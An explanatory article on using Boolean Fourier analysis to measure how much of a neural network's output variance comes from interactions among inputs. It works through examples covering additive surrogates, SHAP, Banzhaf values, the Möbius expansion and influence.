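# Boolean Analysis of Interactions as a Test of Additive Models of Neural Networks

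## Additive effects and interactions between inputs

An additive model describes a system's output as a constant plus a separate contribution from each input, which stays the same whatever the other inputs are. Researchers often describe neural networks this way because a list of contributions is easier to interpret than the millions or billions of learned numbers a network uses to compute its output. Boolean analysis tests how accurate this description is. The analyst gives each input feature two possible values (a word present or masked, one wording or another), runs the network on many combinations of these values, and measures how much of the variation in the output comes from individual features and how much from interactions among pairs, triples and larger sets.

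### A two-word example

Suppose a network scores film reviews, with positive numbers for praise and negative numbers for complaint, and we vary only whether the words "funny" and "moving" are present. The score is 0 with neither word, 1 with "funny" alone, 2 with "moving" alone and 3 with both. An additive model that starts from 0 and adds 1 for "funny" and 2 for "moving" reproduces all four scores. The first three scores are enough to build this model, which then predicts the fourth correctly.

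Now let the two words be "good" and "not". Suppose the score is 0 with neither word, 2 with "good" alone, −1 with "not" alone, and −2 with both, because "not good" is a criticism. The separate effects add up to +1, but the actual score is −2. The difference of −3 is an interaction, which is the part of a joint effect that the separate effects do not account for.

A fairer additive model would use all four scores and minimize the average squared error. It predicts 0.75, 1.25, −1.75 and −1.25, missing every score by 0.75. The prediction is too high when neither or both words are present and too low when exactly one is. The model leaves about 26% of the variance in the scores unexplained. "Good" raises the score by 2 when "not" is absent and lowers it by 1 when "not" is present, but the model assigns it the average effect, +0.5, in every review.

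### AND, OR and XOR

Those errors have one sign when the inputs agree and the other when they differ, which is the pattern of the logical operation XOR ("exclusive or"). Every interaction between two switches contains this pattern, including the familiar AND, where both inputs must be on, and OR, where either is enough.

| X₁ | X₂ | AND | OR | XOR | Best additive fit to AND | Best additive fit to OR | Best additive fit to XOR |
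|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.5 |

AND and OR look like two different kinds of interaction. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, rewrote both as single-input effects plus an XOR term. Let C be XOR centred on zero, so that C is +1 when the inputs differ and −1 when they agree. Then:

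AND = 0.25 + 0.5(X₁ − 0.5) + 0.5(X₂ − 0.5) − 0.25 C

OR = 0.75 + 0.5(X₁ − 0.5) + 0.5(X₂ − 0.5) + 0.25 C

When both inputs are on, C is −1 and the first line gives 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1. The single-input effects are the same in both lines, and the interaction has the same size but the opposite sign. Each of the three varying terms moves between −0.25 and +0.25, so each carries a third of the variance. An additive model therefore captures two thirds of the variance in AND and in OR, but none in XOR, where its best prediction is a constant 0.5.

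The rewriting matters because the same function can be written in ways that give contradictory accounts of its effects. One can write AND as the product X₁X₂, with no single-input effects, or in the form above, where those effects dominate. Lengerich and colleagues resolve this with a definition that assigns single inputs all the variance they can explain and counts only the remainder as interaction. Boolean analysis follows the same convention.

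This rewriting can overturn conclusions. An earlier study used simulated data, with labels such as "interaction only" and "synergistic", to test whether random forests (a method that combines many decision trees) can learn interactions between genetic variants, and its answer was pessimistic. When Lengerich and colleagues rewrote the simulations, the interaction had the same strength, 0.25, in both of these datasets. The single-variant effects differed, at 0.5 each in the "interaction only" data and 1.5 each in the "synergistic" data. In their interpretation, the forests had been detecting interactions all along, but more readily when the variants also had strong effects of their own. In a model of Californian house prices, the raw interaction between latitude and longitude placed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. The same rewriting removed this error.

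### What rests on additivity

Two popular explanation methods give one number per feature. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple model to the network's predictions near one particular input. For a text or an image, this can be a linear model whose inputs are which words or image segments are present. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses a formula from game theory to average how much a feature adds across every order in which the features could be introduced. Both are additive feature attribution methods, which *midr* (2025) describes as breaking a single prediction into a baseline plus the contributions of simplified features.

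SHAP's contributions always sum to the prediction. Lundberg and Lee derived the method in 2017 from three axioms, one of which requires this. Their theorem, as described in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), is that the axioms leave only one solution once the analyst has fixed what the model outputs when features are missing. But the contributions also sum to the prediction for XOR, which is not additive, so the sum is no evidence that a network is additive. SHAP can also give the same contributions for different functions, such as AND, OR and the average of two switches. With both switches on and "both off" as the baseline, all three functions output 1, and SHAP gives each input 0.5. With one switch off, AND outputs 0, OR outputs 1 and the average is 0.5.

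According to *Beyond feature attribution* (2026), additive explanations include interactions in the values of single features, so users may conclude that the model evaluates each feature independently. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) states that gradient-based attribution methods can also hide interactions.

Prediction depends on additivity even more directly. Twenty switches have 1,048,576 combinations, but an additive model has only 21 parameters. If the network is additive, 21 well-chosen runs are enough to predict its output for the rest. If it is not, these predictions can be wrong, as in the "not good" example above.

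Interactions can also mislead audits that test one change at a time. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a CV-screening network reacts to signs of ethnic origin, and changes the name, restores it, then changes the postcode. If the network marks an applicant down only when both change (an AND), neither test shows an effect. If either cue is enough for the network to mark the applicant down (an OR) and the CV contains both, removing one changes nothing, and the auditor may wrongly conclude that neither matters.

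### Log-odds and surrogate models

An additive fit needs an output that can go on rising or falling as contributions accumulate. Probabilities cannot. If a network answers "yes" with probability 60%, two changes that each add 30 points would have to produce 120%. The usual remedy is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two answers:

log-odds = log [ P(yes) / P(no) ]

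On the log-odds scale, with natural logarithms, a probability of 50% corresponds to 0, 73% to 1, 88% to 2 and 95% to 3, and the scale has no upper limit. Generalized additive models, the standard statistical models in which each feature contributes through its own curve, use the same scale for classification (Enouen and Liu, 2022, *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection*). The choice of scale can create or remove interactions, because a logarithm turns a product into a sum.

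A surrogate model is a simple function fitted to a network's outputs to describe its behaviour. In *Model Hypnosis*, Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026) varied parts of the prompt that were irrelevant to the question and fitted additive surrogates to the log-odds of language models choosing between two answers. They judged each surrogate by its held-out R², the fraction of variance it predicts on combinations of these variations not used in the fitting. The values ranged from roughly 0.3 to 0.99, with a median of about 0.75, so the surrogates captured nearly all the variance for some pairs of model and prompt and less than half for others.

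A surrogate with an R² of 0.75 leaves a quarter of the variance unpredicted, and the R² doesn't show where that variance comes from. Some of it may be estimation error. The rest could come from interactions between a few pairs of inputs, which an analyst could add to the surrogate, or from interactions among eight or ten inputs, which are too numerous to list.

### The test in plain words

The test for additivity switches each feature on or off independently, with equal probability. Independence matters because the effects of two features that always change together can't be separated. The test then finds the additive model with the smallest mean squared error and divides the remaining variance among pairs, triples and larger sets of features. The number of features in a term is its order, and the interaction share is the fraction of the variance at order 2 and above.

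Twenty switches give 20 single effects, 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. If pairs account for nearly all the variance that the additive model leaves unexplained, a surrogate with 190 extra terms fixes the problem, and a few of those terms may account for most of the improvement. But checking only pairs can miss larger interactions. For example, the XOR of three switches is on when an odd number of them are on. No single switch or pair has any effect on average, and all the variance comes from the triple.

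### Where the method comes from

The experimental design comes from agricultural statistics. In the first half of the twentieth century, Ronald Fisher developed factorial experiments at the Rothamsted research station in England. These experiments test every combination of several factors instead of changing one factor at a time. A method of analysis named after Frank Yates codes the low level of each factor as −1 and the high level as +1, and estimates the effect of each factor and every interaction. The number of combinations soon became unmanageable, and in 1945 David Finney introduced designs that leave most of them out. Such designs assume that high-order interactions are small. Crop researchers used this as a working assumption, but a test of an additive model of a neural network has to establish whether it is true.

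Statisticians later extended the same decomposition from designed experiments to functions in general. The functional analysis of variance splits any function of several variables into a constant, functions of one variable, functions of two, and so on, and requires each piece to be uncorrelated with any function of only some of its variables. Lengerich and colleagues point out that when features are discrete and every combination of values has equal weight, this is the same as the statistician's "effect coding", which codes a two-valued feature as −1 and +1.

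Theoretical computer scientists came to the subject through circuits, voting rules and error-correcting codes. O'Donnell, in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, the textbook of that field, first published in 2014, shows that every function of ±1 inputs is a weighted sum of products of those inputs, in exactly one way. The weights are the function's Fourier coefficients. His opening example is the larger of two inputs:

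max(x₁, x₂) = ½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ − ½x₁x₂

This is OR again, on a scale from −1 to +1. The product x₁x₂ is +1 when the inputs are equal and −1 when they differ, so it is the centred XOR with its sign reversed.

### Existence, size and harm

People often conflate three questions about interactions in neural networks: whether interactions exist, how much variance they account for, and whether ignoring them causes problems for a particular use.

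In the definition that Enouen and Liu use, a set of features interacts if the output cannot be written as a sum of functions that each leave out one member of the set. Even the smallest deviation from such a sum counts, so almost any trained network probably has interactions. For yes-or-no outputs, O'Donnell (2021), a later edition of the textbook, includes the theorem that a function with only the values −1 and +1 and no interactions must be a constant, a copy of one input, or the reverse of one input. Any classifier whose final label depends on two or more switches therefore has interactions, so finding them is little help in judging how badly an additive model fits.

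The interaction share is much more informative, but it is an average over all combinations. Suppose each of ten switches adds 1 to a score when on and subtracts 1 when off, and having all ten on also subtracts 20. The interaction share is about 4%, but in the one combination out of 1,024 where all ten are on, the best additive model predicts about +9.8 and the true score is −10. Such a rare error may be acceptable when predicting typical scores, but not when searching for dangerous combinations.

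So the harm from leaving out interactions depends on the use, and sometimes there is hardly any. Enouen and Liu trained networks with a cap on interaction order to predict outcomes from MIMIC-III, a set of intensive-care records. They scored each network on how well it ranked positive cases above negative ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The purely additive network scored 0.848. Allowing pairs raised this to 0.855 and allowing triples to 0.856, while an ordinary network with no cap scored 0.844. Every network was trained directly on the records, so the comparison does not measure how additive the ordinary network was. It does suggest that leaving out interactions lowers the score by less than 0.01 when ranking these patients.

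In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) study how hard it is to explain a network's decision by finding the smallest set of features that provably fixes it, whatever values the other features take within an allowed range. For networks built to be purely additive, the number of calls to a verification program grows at most in proportion to the number of features. If the design allows interactions, even of some small fixed order, the problem becomes as hard in the worst case as for an unrestricted network, and under standard assumptions the number of calls grows exponentially.

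An example from the same paper partly explains why. A score is the sum of two parts that share one free input. Switching that input moves one part from −2 to 3 and the other from 3 to −2, so the total stays at 1 and the decision does not change. A check that finds the worst case of each part separately and adds them gets −4, so it rejects the explanation. Refaeli and colleagues recover efficient methods by accepting this more cautious check, or by requiring interactions to be sparse and overlap little. Neither condition refers to the share of variance due to interactions.

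## Splitting the variance of a model's response by interaction order

To find the interaction share of a network's response, the analyst rewrites the response as a weighted sum of products of the ±1 inputs, squares the weights and adds up the squares order by order. With a handful of inputs the whole calculation fits on a page. Take a score that depends on three switches, each equal to +1 when on and −1 when off:

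| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | 2.1 |
| + | + | − | 2.7 |
| + | − | + | 0.1 |
| + | − | − | 1.1 |
| − | + | + | −0.7 |
| − | + | − | 0.3 |
| − | − | + | −1.1 |
| − | − | − | −0.5 |

These scores come from the formula

f = 0.5 + x₁ + 0.6x₂ − 0.4x₃ + 0.3x₁x₂ + 0.1x₁x₂x₃

An analyst who tests a network has only the table and must work back to the formula.

### The Fourier expansion

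The formula is the Fourier expansion of the table. For n inputs, the expansion has the form

f(x) = sum over all sets S of f̂(S) · x_S

where x_S is the product of the inputs in S (for the empty set, it is 1) and the number f̂(S) is the Fourier coefficient of S. There are 2ⁿ sets, so three inputs give eight coefficients: a constant, three single inputs, three pairs and one triple. In the example, the pairs {1,3} and {2,3} have coefficient zero.

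O’Donnell proves by interpolation that every table of outputs has such an expansion. The product

(1 + x₁)/2 · (1 − x₂)/2 · (1 + x₃)/2

equals 1 at the combination (+, −, +) and 0 at the other seven. Multiply it by the score at that combination, 0.1, do the same for the other seven combinations, and the sum reproduces the whole table. Expanding the brackets leaves only products of distinct inputs. The expansion is unique because there are 2ⁿ products and 2ⁿ rows in the table, so no product is a combination of the others.

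A second formula gives each coefficient directly:

f̂(S) = average of f(x) · x_S over all 2ⁿ combinations

It works because the products for different sets are uncorrelated. Multiplying x₁x₂ by x₁x₃, for example, gives x₂x₃, since x₁² is always 1, and x₂x₃ is +1 in half of the combinations and −1 in the other half. Multiplying f by x_S and averaging therefore removes every term except the one for S. For the pair {1,2} in the example, the calculation is

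(2.1 + 2.7 − 0.1 − 1.1 + 0.7 − 0.3 − 1.1 − 0.5) / 8 = 2.4 / 8 = 0.3

In these terms, a set of inputs interacts under Enouen and Liu's definition if some set containing all of them has a nonzero coefficient. In the example, x₁ and x₃ interact because the triple's coefficient is nonzero, although the coefficient of their own pair is zero.

At least half of all yes-or-no functions contain every possible interaction. Half of them output 1 on an odd number of input combinations and 0 on the rest. Each coefficient of such a function is a sum of an odd number of +1s and −1s, divided by 2ⁿ, so it cannot be zero.

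### Parseval's identity and the weight at each order

Parseval's identity states that the average of the squared output equals the sum of the squared coefficients:

average of f(x)² = sum over all S of f̂(S)²

The proof is to square the expansion, which produces a term f̂(S)f̂(T)x_S x_T for every pair of sets S and T. Each term averages to zero unless S = T. In the example, the squared scores average 1.87, which is also the sum of the squared coefficients 0.25, 1, 0.36, 0.16, 0.09 and 0.01.

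The constant 0.5 is the mean of the scores. Leaving out its square gives the variance, 1.87 − 0.25 = 1.62, and each remaining squared coefficient is a separate part of it. Adding these parts up over all sets of k inputs gives the Fourier weight at order k:

| Order | Terms | Weight | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁, x₂, x₃ | 1 + 0.36 + 0.16 = 1.52 | 93.8% |
| 2 | x₁x₂ | 0.09 | 5.6% |
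| 3 | x₁x₂x₃ | 0.01 | 0.6% |

Interactions account for 6.2% of the variance. Squaring the coefficients makes small ones look even smaller. The three-way interaction's coefficient is a tenth of x₁'s, so its weight is a hundredth of x₁'s.

The share of variance does not always fall as the order rises. The majority vote of three inputs, which O'Donnell uses as a running example, has the expansion ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃. Three quarters of its variance is at order 1, none at order 2 and a quarter at order 3. An analyst who added all three pairwise terms to the additive model would explain no more of the variance, and might wrongly conclude that the remaining quarter was noise.

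The shares also omit the direction of effects. Biologists run the same calculation on fitness landscapes, which assign a measure of reproductive success to each combination of mutations, and *Universality classes of interaction structures for NK fitness landscapes* (2017) notes that the weights by order do not reveal whether a mutation switches from helpful to harmful depending on the others. Compare f with

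g = 0.5 + 1.2x₁ + 0.2x₂ − 0.2x₃ + 0.3x₁x₂ + 0.1x₁x₂x₃

Both functions have a variance of 1.62 and the same three shares. In f, turning x₂ on always raises the score. In g, it raises the score by 0.8 or 1.2 when x₁ is on, but when x₁ is off it either lowers the score by 0.4 or has no effect. The analyst has to examine the individual coefficients to find such reversals.

### Why the order-1 share is the R² of the best additive model

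With two-valued inputs, every additive model has the form

a(x) = c₀ + c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ

because a contribution with one value for "on" and another for "off" is a constant plus a multiple of x_i. The error f − a has its own Fourier expansion. Its constant is f̂(∅) − c₀, its coefficient for input i is f̂({i}) − c_i, and its coefficients at order 2 and above are those of f, since the additive model has no such terms. By Parseval's identity, the mean squared error is

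(f̂(∅) − c₀)² + sum over i of (f̂({i}) − c_i)² + sum over sets of two or more inputs of f̂(S)²

The choice of c affects only the first two parts, and both are zero when each c equals the corresponding Fourier coefficient. So the best additive model consists of the order-0 and order-1 terms of the expansion. Its error is the weight at order 2 and above, and its R² is the order-1 weight divided by the variance.

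In the example, this model is 0.5 + x₁ + 0.6x₂ − 0.4x₃. Its error is 0.4 in size on four of the scores and 0.2 on the other four, so the mean squared error is (0.16 + 0.04)/2 = 0.10, which equals the combined weight of the pair and the triple. The R² is 1 − 0.10/1.62, or 93.8%.

The same argument applies to any maximum order. The best model with pairs keeps orders 0 to 2 and has an R² of 99.4% here. Adding the pairs doesn't change the single-input coefficients, because every combination has equal weight, which makes the products uncorrelated. In an ordinary regression with correlated predictors, adding terms usually changes the existing coefficients.

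The order-1 share is also the highest R² that a fitted additive surrogate can reach over all combinations. A surrogate fitted to only some of the combinations has slightly wrong coefficients, and by Parseval's identity the squares of those errors add to its mean squared error. On a small held-out set, its R² can exceed the order-1 share by chance.

### The fast Walsh-Hadamard transform

Applying the averaging formula to each set separately means summing 2ⁿ signed outputs 2ⁿ times, or 64 terms for three inputs and more than a million for ten. The fast Walsh-Hadamard transform computes all the coefficients with far fewer operations by handling one input at a time. For each pair of rows that differ only in that input, it replaces the two numbers with their sum and difference. After the last input, the analyst divides each result by 2ⁿ.

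| Combination | Score | After x₃ | After x₂ | After x₁ | Divided by 8 | Coefficient of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| + + + | 2.1 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 0.5 | constant |
| + + − | 2.7 | −0.6 | −1.6 | −3.2 | −0.4 | x₃ |
| + − + | 0.1 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.6 | x₂ |
| + − − | 1.1 | −1.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | x₂x₃ |
| − + + | −0.7 | −0.4 | −2.0 | 8.0 | 1.0 | x₁ |
| − + − | 0.3 | −1.0 | −1.6 | 0 | 0 | x₁x₃ |
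| − − + | −1.1 | −1.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0.3 | x₁x₂ |
| − − − | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | x₁x₂x₃ |

The first step replaces the top two scores, 2.1 and 2.7, with their sum, 4.8, and their difference, −0.6. The second step pairs the first row with the third and the second with the fourth, and does the same in the lower half. The third step pairs the upper half with the lower half. After this step, the minus signs in the first column show which inputs are in each row's set.

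Each step takes 2ⁿ additions or subtractions and there are n steps, so the total is n·2ⁿ, which is 24 for three inputs, 10,240 for ten and about 21 million for twenty. Without the shortcut, twenty inputs would need about 1.1 trillion. O'Donnell credits the algorithm to a 1963 work by Lechner and calls it the method of choice for a generic function.

Running the network 2ⁿ times to fill in the table therefore usually takes longer than the arithmetic. With more than about twenty inputs, the analyst usually has to estimate the weights from a sample of combinations.

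Boix-Adsera and Tessler did the exact calculation on two language models. They assigned two randomly chosen animals to each position in a list and put every possible list into a fixed prompt that asked whether the model preferred the number 5 or the number 7. They applied the transform to the log-odds of the answers. Lists of 10, 12 and 14 animals required 1,024, 4,096 and 16,384 prompts, and they repeated the procedure with 16 draws of animals for each length. Their algorithm squares the coefficients before adding them up, but the definition printed above it leaves out the square. The algorithm is correct, because without squares positive and negative coefficients would cancel.

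In *SHAP values via sparse Fourier representation*, Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause (2024) divide their products of inputs by √2ⁿ, which makes every coefficient √2ⁿ times larger than in the convention used here. They also code an "off" input as +1, which reverses the sign of every odd-order coefficient. Neither difference changes the shares, as long as the analyst divides by the variance on the same scale.

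### What a function without structure looks like

An order-1 share of 93.8% sounds high, but even random numbers have some weight at order 1. Suppose the score for each combination is an independent random draw. No set of inputs then has any advantage over another, so all the nonconstant coefficients have the same expected square. The expected share at order k is simply the proportion of nonempty sets that have k members:

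expected share at order k = C(n,k) / (2ⁿ − 1)

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k inputs out of n.

| Order | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 inputs | 42.9% | 42.9% | 14.3% | | | | | | | |
| 10 inputs | 1.0% | 4.4% | 11.7% | 20.5% | 24.6% | 20.5% | 11.7% | 4.4% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

The same order-1 share is much stronger evidence of structure with ten inputs than with three. If scores are drawn at random from a normal distribution, about 0.7% of three-input functions have an order-1 share of 93.8% or more. With ten inputs, the order-1 share averages 1% and typically varies by only 0.4 percentage points, so a share of 93.8% would almost never occur. With two inputs, the expected order-1 and order-2 shares are two thirds and one third, exactly the shares of AND and OR, so an additive fit that explains two thirds of the variance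 does no better than the average for random scores.

Complete randomness is an easy baseline to beat. *Exact Results for Amplitude Spectra of Fitness Landscapes* (Neidhart, Szendro and Krug, 2013) also derives the shares for a more structured model, introduced by the biologist Stuart Kauffman. Its output is a sum of many parts, each a random function of its own small group of k inputs. Leaving out the constant, the expected weight at order q is a fraction C(k,q)/(2ᵏ − 1) of the total. This fraction depends on k, but not on the total number of inputs or on which inputs are grouped together. With groups of two, the order-1 share is 67%, even if there are 100 inputs. With groups of four, the order-1 share is 27% and the order-2 share is 40%.

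Random functions of pairs of inputs are a more demanding baseline for a network with many inputs. They produce an order-1 share of 67%, far above what a purely random function of all the inputs would give, even though they have no tendency towards additivity within each pair.

Measurement noise also has the profile of a random function. If an analyst estimates each output from a few sampled answers, independent errors with variance σ² add σ²/2ⁿ to the expected square of every coefficient. With ten inputs, about 99% of the noise falls at order 2 and above, where it looks like interaction.

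Neidhart and colleagues also distinguish two ways to average over several functions, which can give different results when an analyst combines several prompts. Suppose the response to one prompt has a variance of 1 and an interaction share of 50%, and the response to another has a variance of 9 and an interaction share of 10%. The average of the two shares is 30%, but the total interaction weight divided by the total variance is (0.5 + 0.9)/10, or 14%. The average share describes a typical prompt, while the pooled share gives more weight to prompts where the inputs change the response most. Boix-Adsera and Tessler report the average share.

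### Banzhaf and Shapley values

Several importance scores from game theory are combinations of Fourier coefficients. The Banzhaf value of an input is the average change in the output when the input goes from off to on, with all settings of the other inputs weighted equally. Turning on x_i changes the output by twice the sum of the terms that contain x_i, with x_i itself removed from each product. Averaging over the other inputs removes all of these except the order-1 term, so

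Banzhaf value of input i = 2 · f̂({i})

The three Banzhaf values in the example are 2, 1.2 and −0.8, and they contain the same information as the slopes of the best additive model. An input can have a Banzhaf value of zero if its effect reverses depending on the settings of the other inputs, but its influence stays positive because it averages squared changes.

*High Dimensional Model Explanations* (Patel, Strobel and Zick, 2020) uses the Banzhaf interaction index, which extends this value to sets of inputs. For two inputs, the index takes the change in the model's output when both turn on, subtracts the changes when each turns on alone, and averages the result over all settings of the remaining inputs. In one example, a small decision tree predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. For one person, with age and education set to their actual values, the tree gave a probability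 of 0.15. Also setting marital status to its actual value raised this to 0.67, setting capital gains instead left it at 0.15, and setting both gave 1.00. The interaction with these settings of age and education is therefore 1.00 − 0.67 − 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.33.

For a set S of k inputs, the index equals 2ᵏ · f̂(S), so indices of different orders need rescaling before comparison. In the running example, the triple has an index of 8 × 0.1 = 0.8, the same size as the Banzhaf value of x₃, but the triple accounts for 0.01 of the variance while x₃ on its own accounts for 0.16.

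The Shapley value, on which SHAP is based, averages an input's effect over every order of turning the inputs on. Consider what happens to a single Fourier term, say 0.1x₁x₂x₃, as they turn on one by one. The product starts at −1, changes sign each time one of its members turns on, and ends at +1. A product of an even number of inputs also changes sign at each step, but it starts at +1 and ends there too, so its total change is zero. By symmetry, all members of a set receive the same average amount. Each therefore gets 2/k times the coefficient if the number of members k is odd, and nothing if it is even:

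Shapley value of input i = 2 · sum over odd-sized sets S containing i of f̂(S) / |S|

For x₁, this gives 2 × (1 + 0.1/3) = 2.067.

| Input | Fourier coefficient | Banzhaf value | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.067 |
| x₂ | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.267 |
| x₃ | −0.4 | −0.8 | −0.733 |

The Shapley values add up to 2.6, the difference between the score with everything on (2.1) and the score with everything off (−0.5). The Banzhaf values add up to 2.4 because they leave out the triple.

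Pair terms have no effect on these Shapley values. If the coefficient of x₁x₂ were 3 instead of 0.3, all three values would stay the same, but the interaction share would rise from 6% to 86%. This also explains why SHAP gives 0.5 to each input for AND, OR and the average of two switches. All three functions have order-1 coefficients of 0.25 and differ only in the constant and the pair term.

The cancellation depends on comparing "all on" with "all off". Gorji and colleagues derived the general formula, in which the case being explained may match the comparison cases, known as the background data, on some inputs. A term's contribution depends on how many of its inputs differ between the two cases. If exactly one member of a pair differs, the pair term contributes to the value of that input. When the background contains all eight combinations equally often, the Shapley values of the (+, +,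 +) case become 1.183, 0.783 and −0.367, and x₁ and x₂ each receive half of the pair's coefficient.

Gorji and colleagues use the formula to compute SHAP values faster. They approximate a model with a limited number of Fourier terms and then calculate the SHAP values from the coefficients, which avoids summing over every subset of features. On their four datasets, their method was between 10 and 10,000 times faster than LinRegShap, which estimates the values by regression.

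### The Möbius expansion

Many explanation methods code inputs as 1 for present and 0 for absent. Writing z for inputs coded this way, the example becomes

f = −0.5 + 1.6z₁ + 0.8z₂ − 0.6z₃ + 0.8z₁z₂ − 0.4z₁z₃ − 0.4z₂z₃ + 0.8z₁z₂z₃

This is the Möbius expansion, and game theorists call its coefficients Harsanyi dividends. The coefficient of a set is the output when only that set is on, minus the coefficients of all its proper subsets. For the pair {1,2}, this equals the output with both on, minus the outputs with each on alone, plus the output with neither on, or 2.7 − 1.1 − 0.3 + (−0.5) = 0.8.

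Both formulas reproduce the same eight scores, but their interaction terms differ. The Fourier expansion has one pairwise term and a small three-way term, while the Möbius expansion has three pairwise terms and a three-way term as large as the effect of z₂. They differ because a Möbius coefficient measures an effect with all other inputs off, while a Fourier coefficient averages over their settings. For example, the interaction between inputs 1 and 3 is −0.4 when x₂ is off, which is the Möbius coefficient, and +0.4 when x₂ is on. These values average to zero, so the pair's Fourier coefficient is zero.

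Möbius coefficients do not split the variance. In the example, their squares, leaving out the constant, add up to 5.16, while the variance is 1.62. The products are correlated. For example, z₁z₂ can be 1 only when z₁ is 1, and the correlation between the two is 0.58. The products therefore form a basis but not an orthonormal one, contrary to an appendix to the paper by Patel and colleagues.

For the same reason, fitted coefficients in 0/1 coding change as the analyst adds higher-order terms. The best additive fit to the example has a slope of 2 for z₁. Adding pairs changes this to 1.4, and adding the triple changes it to 1.6. In ±1 coding, the coefficient of x₁ is 1 in all three models. However, Patel and colleagues state that in the best 0/1 fit of order k, the coefficients of the k-input products are Banzhaf interaction indices.

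To convert from one expansion to the other, replace each z with (1 + x)/2. A Möbius term with k inputs and coefficient m then becomes 2ᵏ Fourier terms, one for every subset of those inputs, each with coefficient m/2ᵏ. The AND of n switches shows the effect at its most extreme. In 0/1 coding it is the single product z₁z₂…zₙ. In ±1 coding it is

AND = (1 + x₁)/2 · (1 + x₂)/2 · … · (1 + xₙ)/2

and expanding the brackets gives 2ⁿ terms, all with coefficient 1/2ⁿ. Because the coefficients are equal, the shares of AND match the random baseline exactly. For ten switches, 1% of the variance is at order 1 and 25% at order 5. From the shares alone, an analyst could not distinguish a simple rule ("respond only if all ten are present") from random scores.

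Parity, the product x₁x₂…xₙ, is the opposite case. It is a single Fourier term, but replacing each xᵢ with 2zᵢ − 1 turns it into 2ⁿ Möbius terms, whose coefficients double in size with each increase in order, up to 2ⁿ.

So terms can shrink as their order rises in one expansion but not in the other. In the earlier example, ten switches each add 1 to a score or subtract 1 from it, and the score loses a further 20 when all ten are on. Its Möbius expansion has a coefficient of 2 for each switch and −20 for the set of ten, so the highest-order coefficient is the largest in magnitude. Yet the score's interaction share is only about 4%.

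Conversely, the Möbius coefficients can shrink quickly with order even when the best additive model explains none of the variance. Suppose there are eleven switches, and the score is five times the number that are on, minus 1 for every pair of switches that are both on. The Möbius coefficients are 5 for single inputs, −1 for pairs and zero for all higher orders. The score is the same when K switches are on as when 11 − K are on, so turning on any one switch does not change the score on average over the settings of the others. All the order-1 Fourier coefficients are therefore zero, and the best additive model is a constant.

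The Möbius expansion also depends on which value of each input counts as "off". For example, swapping the labels of all n inputs turns the Möbius expansion of AND from one term into 2ⁿ terms. The Fourier weights stay the same, because swapping an input's labels only reverses the signs of some Fourier coefficients. Möbius coefficients are a reasonable choice for studying what happens as features are added to a particular starting point, such as an empty review. For the average error of an additive model over all combinations, the Fourier weights are the right measure.

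The highest order present is the same in both expansions. *Beyond expressiveness in pairwise and higher-order models* (Rommens, Traversa and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for systems whose parts update one another's states. Each update rule has a minimum number of variables that must act jointly in at least one term, however the rule is split into a sum. No change of coding can turn the three-input example into a sum of pairwise terms, although the triple accounts for 0.6% of the variance in one expansion and has one of the larger coefficients in the other.

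## Influence: how much the output changes when inputs are flipped

A full split of the variance needs the output for every combination of inputs, but an upper limit on the interaction share is much cheaper. The analyst picks a random combination, flips one input and records how far the output moves. The influence of input i is the average squared half-change:

Inf_i = average of [(f(x) − f(x with input i flipped)) / 2]²

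*Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (Haris, Zhang and Yoshida, 2026) uses this definition for functions with real-valued outputs, such as scores or log-odds. Influence in this sense is unrelated to the influence functions that trace a prediction back to training examples. The formula halves the change because moving xᵢ from −1 to +1 changes a term cxᵢ by 2c, and half of that is the coefficient c.

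The three-input example from the previous section is f = 0.5 + x₁ + 0.6x₂ − 0.4x₃ + 0.3x₁x₂ + 0.1x₁x₂x₃. Flipping x₁ changes the score by 2.8, 2.4, 1.2 or 1.6, depending on the other two inputs. Halving these changes gives 1.4, 1.2, 0.6 and 0.8, and the squares of these values average 1.10. The same calculation gives 0.46 for x₂ and 0.17 for x₃.

For a classifier's label, influence can be defined more simply as the probability that flipping the input changes the label. *Harmonic Analysis of Boolean Networks* (Heckel, Schober and Bossert, 2011) uses this definition for networks of on-off switches that model gene regulation. With labels coded −1 and +1, the half-change is either 0 or 1 in size, so the two definitions agree. With labels coded 0 and 1, the squared half-change is either 0 or a quarter, so the analyst has to multiply its average by four to get the probability.

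### Influence in terms of Fourier coefficients

Flipping xᵢ reverses the sign of every term that contains xᵢ and leaves the other terms alone. Subtracting the new output from the old one therefore cancels the terms without xᵢ and doubles the terms with it. Half the difference is the sum of the terms that contain xᵢ, and by Parseval's identity its average square is

Inf_i = sum over all sets S containing i of f̂(S)²

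An input's influence thus combines its own effect with every interaction it takes part in.

| Input | Own squared coefficient | Interactions | Influence | Part due to interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1.00 | 0.09 + 0.01 | 1.10 | 9% |
| x₂ | 0.36 | 0.09 + 0.01 | 0.46 | 22% |
| x₃ | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 6% |

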